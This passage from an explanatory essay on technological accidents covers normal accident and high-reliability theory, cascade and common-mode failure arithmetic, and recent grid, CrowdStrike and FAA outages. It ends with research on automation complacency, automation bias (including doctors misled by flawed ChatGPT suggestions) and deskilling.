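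Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and electricity grids, and called those that avoided serious accidents high-reliability organisations. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. At least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops an aircraft as it lands. Anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until they have solved it or handed it to someone who can. In air traffic control centres, La Porte and Paula Consolini saw colleagues gather behind a busy controller to help watch for problems.

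*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits these researchers found. Staff study near misses and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything strange, and a small group constantly checks whether the system is behaving as its inputs would predict. Teams practise improvising, and decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise.

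These findings show how an organisation could combine central discipline with local judgment, which Perrow thought close to impossible. If such habits reduced the accident rate in the earlier example from one in 10,000 system-years to one in a million, the expected number of accidents would fall from 5 to 0.05, and the chance of at least one would fall to about 5 per cent. An accident would still be inevitable eventually, but few people would plan for it.

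Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The carrier was studied in peacetime, when it could delay or divert aircraft. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which is hardly true of an interactively complex system. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

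The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Perrow similarly criticises accident investigators for blaming a combination of conditions without checking for plants that had the same combination but no accident. Scott Sagan applied both theories to accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Still, air traffic control is encouraging, because planners made it safer by deliberately loosening the coupling.

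### Did Three Mile Island come without warning?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged Perrow's central example, arguing that management failures explain the accident. The history of warnings gives him a strong case.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators saw the pressuriser level rising and cut back the injection of cooling water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. An engineer sent by Babcock & Wilcox to investigate wrote a memo proposing a warning to other plants. His superiors took up the proposal and sent it to the department that dealt with customers, where it stalled. When a colleague raised it with a manager at the water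 cooler, the reply was so vague that he could not tell which danger the manager was dismissing. The warning still had not gone out when the Three Mile Island operators made the same mistake in March 1979.

An engineer at another utility had independently described much the same sequence in a report to the NRC and the manufacturer. The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the NRC and the manufacturer had both disregarded earlier warnings. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) lists the events in Ohio and at a Swiss plant as exact replicas of the accident.

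Perrow described most of these warnings in detail but argued that they stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no workable way of analysing them. Some of the manufacturer's own experts feared that the advice in the memo would cause the pressuriser to fill. Their concern was reasonable, since the instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant and had to be revised.

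This is a good answer to the claim that someone should have read every report, but a weaker one for the Davis-Besse memo. An engineer had already picked out that incident, explained the danger and suggested what to do, and his colleagues pursued the matter for months. Three Mile Island therefore seems a poor example of an accident that nobody could have foreseen, though its operators could not understand it while it was happening.

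Hopkins objected in an earlier paper, *The limits of normal accident theory*, that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its terms are poorly defined. Perrow's chart of systems places assembly lines among the loosely coupled ones. But Downer (2010), who broadly agrees with Perrow, calls them tightly coupled in *Anatomy of a Disaster* because one stoppage halts the whole line. Since even sympathetic readers disagree about assembly lines, they will struggle to classify a national electricity grid.

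### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, thinks Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assume that accidents start with something failing. Her counterexample is the American spacecraft Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated that signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. Similarly, the Merrimack Valley gas regulators responded correctly to the pressure in the wrong pipe.

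Leveson's alternative treats an accident as a failure of control. A process is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, and a controller (a program, a person or a regulator) has to keep it there. The controller needs an accurate picture of the process, kept up to date by feedback. At Three Mile Island, the operators' picture was wrong because the light showed only that a command to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

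Organisations can also fail in this way. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without seeing how their choices would combine. A decision could be sensible for the group that made it and still contribute to the accident.

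Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding back-ups). They agree that redundancy often disappoints. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Engineers also don't need to predict every cause of an accident to limit the harm, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

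Perrow and Leveson's group both recommend simpler designs and looser coupling, so their positions are closer than they may seem. They disagree more about politics than engineering. Perrow doubts that owners will accept the loss of efficiency, while Leveson and her colleagues stress that owners can choose to accept it.

### When the engineering knowledge is wrong

Careful analysis can still fail if engineers are wrong about how their materials behave. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, calls the result an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a belief that was reasonable at the time but false.

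His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 the plane, a Boeing 737, lost about five and a half metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels bordered by straps, so that a tear would open one panel and stop. It had also pressurised and depressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without any major cracks.

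The test section was new, dry and properly glued, but the Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old and had flown short routes in salty air. Gaps in the glue had let in water, which corroded the metal. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and abruptly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

Downer argues that epistemic accidents differ from Perrow's normal accidents in ways that matter for prevention. The exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island will probably never recur, but other old 737s would soon have failed as Aloha's did. Engineers can also learn more from an epistemic accident, because it corrects a false belief. Such accidents are more likely with new technology, which engineers have less experience with.

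A mistaken assumption built into thousands of copies of the same control software can also cause a common-mode failure. Aircraft age at different rates, so one usually fails before the others, and engineers can then inspect the rest. Copies of the same software may give no such warning.

Aloha is an imperfect example because American investigators criticised the airline's maintenance programme, which makes the accident look more avoidable. Downer replies that accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that any airline's maintenance looks messy when examined closely. He may be right, but deciding which beliefs were reasonable takes as much judgment as deciding which systems are complex.

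### Attempts to test the theory

Few researchers have tried to measure Perrow's dimensions. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did so for the petroleum industry, and Perrow reports that their results supported and even extended his theory. Such a study has to rule out the simpler explanation that a more complex refinery leaks more because it has more valves and pipes. More leaks alone would not show that failures were interacting in unforeseen ways.

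*Operationalizing Normal Accident Theory for Safety-Related Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2005) examines computer control in mining. Sammarco calculated 15 measures of complexity from formal models of a system's requirements, then asked 32 people who ran simulations of the system how predictable, observable and usable they found it. Five of the measures correlated with their answers, and participants found the more complex versions harder to predict and follow. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators, but the study measured perceptions in a simulation and did not test whether complex systems have more accidents.

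It is also unclear whether any evidence could settle the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's supporters can say that a complex plant with forty years of safe operation has not had its accident yet, while the other side can say that a high-reliability organisation that has an accident was no longer highly reliable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues (2009) to reconcile the two sides by considering how organisations change over time. On this account, high-reliability theory describes a well-run organisation's earlier period and Perrow's theory its later one. Staff gradually drift from written procedures as they find easier ways to work, which does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that they no longer practise.

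The reconciliation is plausible, but it doesn't make the dispute easier to test if researchers identify the drift only after an accident. They could test it better by rating many plants for complexity, coupling and working habits in advance, then following all of them for years, including those that have no accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that researchers would probably have to count near misses instead.

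The closest thing to a society-wide test came on 1 January 2000, when many computers were at risk of misreading the date. Programmers had spent years fixing the flaw, so the result doesn't show how an unprepared world would have fared. Many systems still failed, including cash machines, traffic lights and equipment at numerous power plants, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow found this very reassuring and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought, and that his theory suits single systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, better than the looser connections between them.

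## How does one fault bring down a whole network?

A software fault in Ohio contributed to a blackout across eight American states and Ontario. The blackout was a cascade, in which each failed power line put more strain on the others. In a separate incident, one defective file disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world. This was a common-mode failure, because all the computers received the same flaw. Both happened after the uneventful start of the year 2000, which had suggested that failures in separate systems usually stay separate. Simple arithmetic explains how each kind of failure can become so large and why everyday experience gives so little warning of it.

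### When each failure causes more

Suppose that each failure in a network causes, on average, r others. One fault then leads to r further failures, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first fault, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. Raising r by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large.

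The total number of failures that follow from one fault varies widely around its average. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes varies at random around r, following a Poisson distribution. About 41 per cent of initial faults then cause nothing further in a network where r is 0.9, and about 37 per cent in one where r is 0.99. An engineer who saw only everyday faults would struggle to tell the two networks apart. But the chance that one fault leads to at least 1,000 failures is about 1 in 100,000 in the first network and 1 in 60 in the second.

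If r reaches 1, the expected total is infinite, and only the size of the network limits the damage. In a real grid, r is higher on hot afternoons, when lines run near capacity, and it tends to rise during a cascade because each lost line shifts its power onto the rest. In *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages* (2012), Ian Dobson found such a rise in an American utility's records. Protective equipment can also lower r by splitting the grid into separate pieces.

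### When back-ups share a flaw

Suppose a hospital has three back-up generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each generator's failures come from something that stops all three, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank. The chance of losing them all is then about

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

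This is 50,000 times the first figure. If 1,000 hospitals each needed their generators once a year, one of them would lose all three about every twenty years.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta, and they commonly assume a value between 1 and 10 per cent. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would improve the hospital's result to 1 in 100,000. Shared failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough of them to measure beta. For identical software, beta can be close to 100 per cent, because copies of a program that receive the same input usually fail in the same way.

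### Networks that depend on each other

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) produced the best-known model of failures passing between networks in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*. Their motivating case was the Italian blackout of September 2003. In their account, the loss of power stations disabled parts of a communications network, which then disabled more power stations. The model works as follows:

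1. A power network and a communications network have the same number of nodes, and links join the nodes within each network at random. Every power node depends on one communications node, and that node depends on it.
2. A fraction of the power nodes fail at random.
3. Each communications node that has lost its partner also fails.
4. In both networks, any node cut off from the largest connected group fails.
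5. The partners of those nodes fail too, which breaks up the networks further. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a large connected group until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed, while the linked pair collapses after about 39 per cent have failed. The working part of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, but the pair still has about 31 per cent of its nodes working just before the threshold, and a few more initial failures take that to zero.

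Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, the few very well-connected nodes in some networks, can become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs withstands random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. In a linked pair, a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

The model gives a precise form to Helbing's general argument that strongly linked systems can fail abruptly. Helbing went further in 2013, arguing that such systems can become unstable without any outside shock, even when skilled managers have all the data. The model does not support this second claim, because in the example above more than a third of the nodes have to fail at the outset.

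The model's assumptions are also harsher than reality. A power station that loses its data link can often keep running at its last setting, and a telephone mast usually has batteries. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) showed that if enough nodes can work without a partner, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual one. Electricity doesn't follow the model's rule about connected groups either. A line can be connected and still fail from overload, while a fragment of the grid with its own generators can keep supplying power.

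These differences can reverse the result. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues modelled how power actually flows and let the communications network help control the grid during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of the model, closer links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable. The danger of a link therefore depends heavily on how engineers design the equipment to behave when the link fails.

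### How blackout sizes vary

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and a colleague examined about fifteen years of North American records and found that large blackouts were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Their data suggested an α between 0 and 1 in the power law that Helbing described. At α = 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, so the few big ones contribute as much to the total loss as the many small ones.

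Their explanation was that a grid drifts towards the point where cascades can become very large. Rising demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts the owners to strengthen the weak lines, and then demand catches up again. In simulations, they found that preventing small blackouts could make large ones more frequent, because the grid then ran closer to its limits. This is some of the best support for the idea that automatic correction replaces many small failures with a few large ones, although it comes from a model.

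Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, but nobody knows exactly how heavy. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) tested records of 211 American blackouts and found that a power law fit reasonably well, but so did a curve with a somewhat thinner tail. They estimated α at about 1.3, which would give blackouts a finite average size, but the estimate used only the sixty or so largest events. The records also count customers or megawatts, but a short blackout over a large area may do less harm than a long one in a single city.

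### August 2003: the alarms stop

The blackout of 14 August 2003 developed slowly for an hour and then spread in minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed it in its *Final Report* (2004).

At about 2.14 p.m. the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The screens stayed on, so nobody realised that the alarms had stopped. When the main server failed, the system automatically moved its programs to a back-up server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the back-up failed 13 minutes later. General Electric, which supplied the software, traced the fault to two processes changing the same data at once, the type of error that had caused overdoses in the Therac-25.

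Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Relays disconnected each line, as they should after a short circuit, and the power moved to other lines. Neighbouring operators phoned to report strange readings, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms and did not recognise an emergency. Smaller lines began to fail under the extra load. The regional coordinator could not help much because its software for assessing the grid was also down for most of the afternoon. An analyst there had switched off the software's automatic updates to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

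Just before 4.06 p.m. a relay on another major line responded to heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line. Automatic protection then drove the cascade, as relays disconnected more lines and generators shut down to avoid damage. Each device followed a rule that made sense locally. By 4.13 p.m. more than 500 generating units had stopped and the cascade was essentially over.

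The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the final line failed might have prevented the wider blackout. Operators had an hour to do it but did not know they needed to, which is the problem Wiener warned about with off switches.

The cascade stopped partly because the disturbance weakened with distance. Strong, dense networks of high-voltage lines to the south and west absorbed the power swings. Lines that opened automatically also separated healthy areas from failing ones, and most of New England kept its supply.

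### July 2024: data centres leave together

In northern Virginia, customers' equipment disconnected itself from a healthy grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, described the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and re-energised it several times, because most faults on overhead lines clear within moments. This one didn't, and the repeated attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds.

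Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when the voltage dips. In many of them, the power supply also counted the dips, and after three within a minute it stayed on back-up power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, disappeared from the grid almost at once. Reuters later reported that about sixty data centres were involved.

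The data centres disconnected because they had similar rules and were exposed to the same voltage dips. This was a common-mode response, in which no data centre caused another to disconnect. The equipment involved worked as intended, including the automatic switch that kept testing the damaged line.

The surplus of power raised the grid's frequency slightly, and the regular controls brought it back within minutes. Voltage rose too, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that normally supports it. The disturbance ended there because the grid was large compared with the lost demand. As data centres grow, such losses become larger relative to the grid, and NERC warned that operators had not planned for losing so much demand at once.

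### July 2024: one file, 8.5 million computers

Nine days later CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a defective file to computers running Windows. Its software runs in the core of the operating system to watch for attacks, and an error there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends it frequent updates automatically so that it can recognise new threats.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The updates could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates had not used the 21st, so the mismatch had done no harm. The file of 19 July did use it, so the program tried to read memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, because the security software loaded early. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved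 the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than one per cent of those running Windows. The faulty file disabled an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. A cascade could not easily match that speed, because the distribution system sent the same fault directly to each computer.

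Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running other operating systems. Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair machines that could no longer start. Technicians often had to fix each one by hand, and some first had to find the key to its encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July.

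The outage then caused further failures inside some organisations. Delta Air Lines lost track of which crews were available and cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, continuing long after most other airlines had recovered. An automatic system had broken the computers in minutes, but repairs took much longer because people had to fix them individually.

### April 2025: Spain and Portugal go dark

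The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with voltage that was too high, whereas most large blackouts involve overloaded lines or too little generation. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the investigators considered it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage.

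Grid operators have to keep voltage within a set range. Generators help by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. If too little equipment absorbs it, voltage rises, particularly when lines are lightly loaded. Shortly before the blackout, power and voltage had been swinging up and down across the grid. The measures operators took calmed these oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage.

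According to the trade publication Digital Substation, generators in Spain began to disconnect at 12.32 p.m. That morning, the grid had met the usual security standard, which requires it to survive the loss of any single component. But then more than 700 megawatts of solar generation disconnected in the Badajoz region, and nearly 1,000 megawatts followed across five provinces within two seconds.

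Generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves from high voltage. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and made the next more likely. Small solar installations also disconnected. According to a summary of the final report in World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, such installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the main transmission lines are within their limits.

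The links with Morocco and France then disconnected. Automatic controls cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Cutting demand corrects a shortage of power, but it also tends to raise voltage. The whole peninsula had lost power by 12:33:29, less than a minute and a half after the first disconnections. No control room could have diagnosed and corrected the problem in that time.

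The final report by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. A 49-member panel, led by experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout, prepared the report. The blackout it describes fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than Three Mile Island does. Still, engineers can look for and correct gaps in voltage control, so the speed of the collapse does not show that it was inevitable.

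The spread stopped when the lines to France disconnected. This left Spain and Portugal without help, but according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, the only disturbance elsewhere was a brief one in a small part of south-west France. Engineers then rebuilt the grid using the links with neighbouring countries and power stations that can start without outside electricity, though some early attempts failed. Power Peak Digest reports that the Portuguese transmission system was fully back at 12.22 a.m., about twelve hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one at 4 a.m., after about fifteen and a half hours.

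### November 2026: the American ground stop

On 13 November 2026 the US government stopped almost all departing flights for nearly five hours after radio and radar links became unreliable. The fault began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre. L3Harris runs the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The work included installing a device that lets old and new parts of the network communicate. Officials said similar devices had gone into service at least 68 times without trouble (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground*, 2026).

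Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the device sent a flood of messages over a back-up copper line.

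The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed older equipment elsewhere, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. By about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 centres that guide high-altitude traffic had unstable connections. Controllers had trouble with their primary and back-up lines. In a recording described by AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*, a Chicago controller reported losing every radio frequency and the software for passing aircraft between controllers. The cascade caused a common-mode failure because the messages spreading from router to router disabled back-ups that relied on the same network.

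Automated systems created and spread the flood, but people had to find its source. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that an FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado hours after the trouble began. L3Harris blocked network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a recently installed device had also malfunctioned. Technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about sixty similar devices as a precaution. Flights resumed at 8.15 p.m.

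The companies and officials involved disagree about the cause:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. It says it has asked a router manufacturer for a software change.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the new device's maker, Juniper, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, says that it isn't a router at all and did not need the multicasting feature that was active on it, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.
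- Cisco made the older routers. Its internal review, which The Wall Street Journal saw, says that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on devices at the edge of the network, although it belongs at the centre. The review also says that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by detecting it late.
- Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had placed and configured the device so that messages kept circulating. In MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he calls this the contractor's error and says the device itself was sound.
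- Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration, but also a "design flaw" in the network that nobody had noticed until three elements combined, as Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies*.

These accounts are all consistent with a flood of messages from a new device overwhelming older ones, and they differ mainly over who should have prevented it. The 68 uneventful installations are evidence against the idea that the two types of equipment cannot work together. But Bedford's mention of a design flaw seems justified, because one remote device could disrupt 17 control centres, and no technician in Arkansas created that weakness.

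Every party has money or reputation at stake, and Duffy and L3Harris disagree about whether the government has had full access to the network's logs. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. Until someone independent examines the logs, any account of the exact sequence of events is provisional.

Some people suspected an AI scheduling tool called SMART, which the FAA had recently started introducing. Its maker denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). None of the explanations above involves the tool.

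### Why the aircraft landed safely

According to Duffy, nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began. *‘I don’t know what to do’* (2026), a news report, puts the number at about 4,000. Its title quotes a student pilot who was on his first solo cross-country flight. A controller near Fort Worth guided him back to his airfield, and every other aircraft also landed safely.

The outage was partial, which helped a great deal. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout, and others came and went. *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*, by Chokshi, describes other ways to communicate that do not all depend on the same equipment, including emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights that a control tower can use to direct a pilot.

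The aircraft did not need the network to keep flying. Pilots had their own instruments, a planned route, and rules to follow if they lost contact. Airliners also carry equipment that warns the crew of nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend. The usual spacing between aircraft allowed for short gaps in radar coverage.

The ground stop then made the remaining work easier because, with few new departures, each landing left controllers with fewer aircraft to watch. An aircraft at the gate is safe, while one in the air has to land before its fuel runs out. Duffy ordered the stop before anyone knew the cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) quotes Bedford recalling the instruction: "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do".

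Distance also protected some traffic. Alaska and Hawaii remained stable, and more than sixty overseas flights left the United States during the stop, according to Lindner in *How some flights were exempt from the US ground stop*.

The ground stop led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days and disrupted over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Air travel can tolerate this because passengers stuck in a terminal are safe, but a water utility or an electricity grid can't safely stop service. Some radar and radio also kept working, so we can't tell from the good outcome how well controllers would have managed thousands of aircraft without either.

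## Can people take over when the automation fails?

Air traffic controllers brought aircraft down safely during the November 2026 ground stop largely by talking to pilots, which they do on every shift. But operators of a heavily automated plant may go years without doing the work they would have to take over if the automation failed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people less able to take over while leaving them responsible for doing so.

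Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Something is probably wrong with the process too by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skill to control a process by hand when they rarely do it. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether a fault or his own actions caused the swings. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. She noted a concern that early automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

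Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. People also can't watch closely for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so plants need alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. When alarms failed in Ohio in August 2003, nobody noticed for over an hour.

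Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning and has few measurements. Later experiments have tested three parts of it: whether people miss failures, follow bad advice, and lose skills.

### Missing a failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simple computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the switching one.

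When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. The problem therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention, and it is likely to occur in control rooms where operators have other work.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected to calling such behaviour complacency. If failures are rare and other work is pressing, it's sensible to check the automation less often, and someone who checks at sensible intervals will still miss some failures. This is a fair defence of the operators, but it also means that telling them to be more careful would not help much.

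### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, both when it gives advice and when it gives no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks with 100 events that required a response. Half had an automated aid that gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

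The aid gave no alert at six of the events, and participants who had it missed 41 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for those without an aid. The aid gave a wrong instruction at six other events, and participants followed it 65 per cent of the time. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking on average that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94.

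The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. It got about eleven more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those twelve were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a power station or an aircraft, such a mistake could easily be a thousand times as harmful.

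Professionals also act on false automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, they said such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

According to NEJM Clinician, the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six fictitious patients. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions given to one group. That group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group given sound advice, according to a newsletter by Patel. The trial had no group without ChatGPT,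 so it does not show whether doctors would do better alone.

### Losing the skill

The clearest evidence of lost flying skill comes from people who stopped flying altogether. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

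In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar split among working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, flew a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even those who rarely practised.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Seven of the sixteen misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors.

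The researchers then blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Half of them went on to trigger it at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in training did no better than the rest.

Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before their years of automated flying, so they can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. The co-pilot in the simulator was working with the researchers and carried out orders but offered no advice, which made the task harder than it would be on a real flight.

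In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

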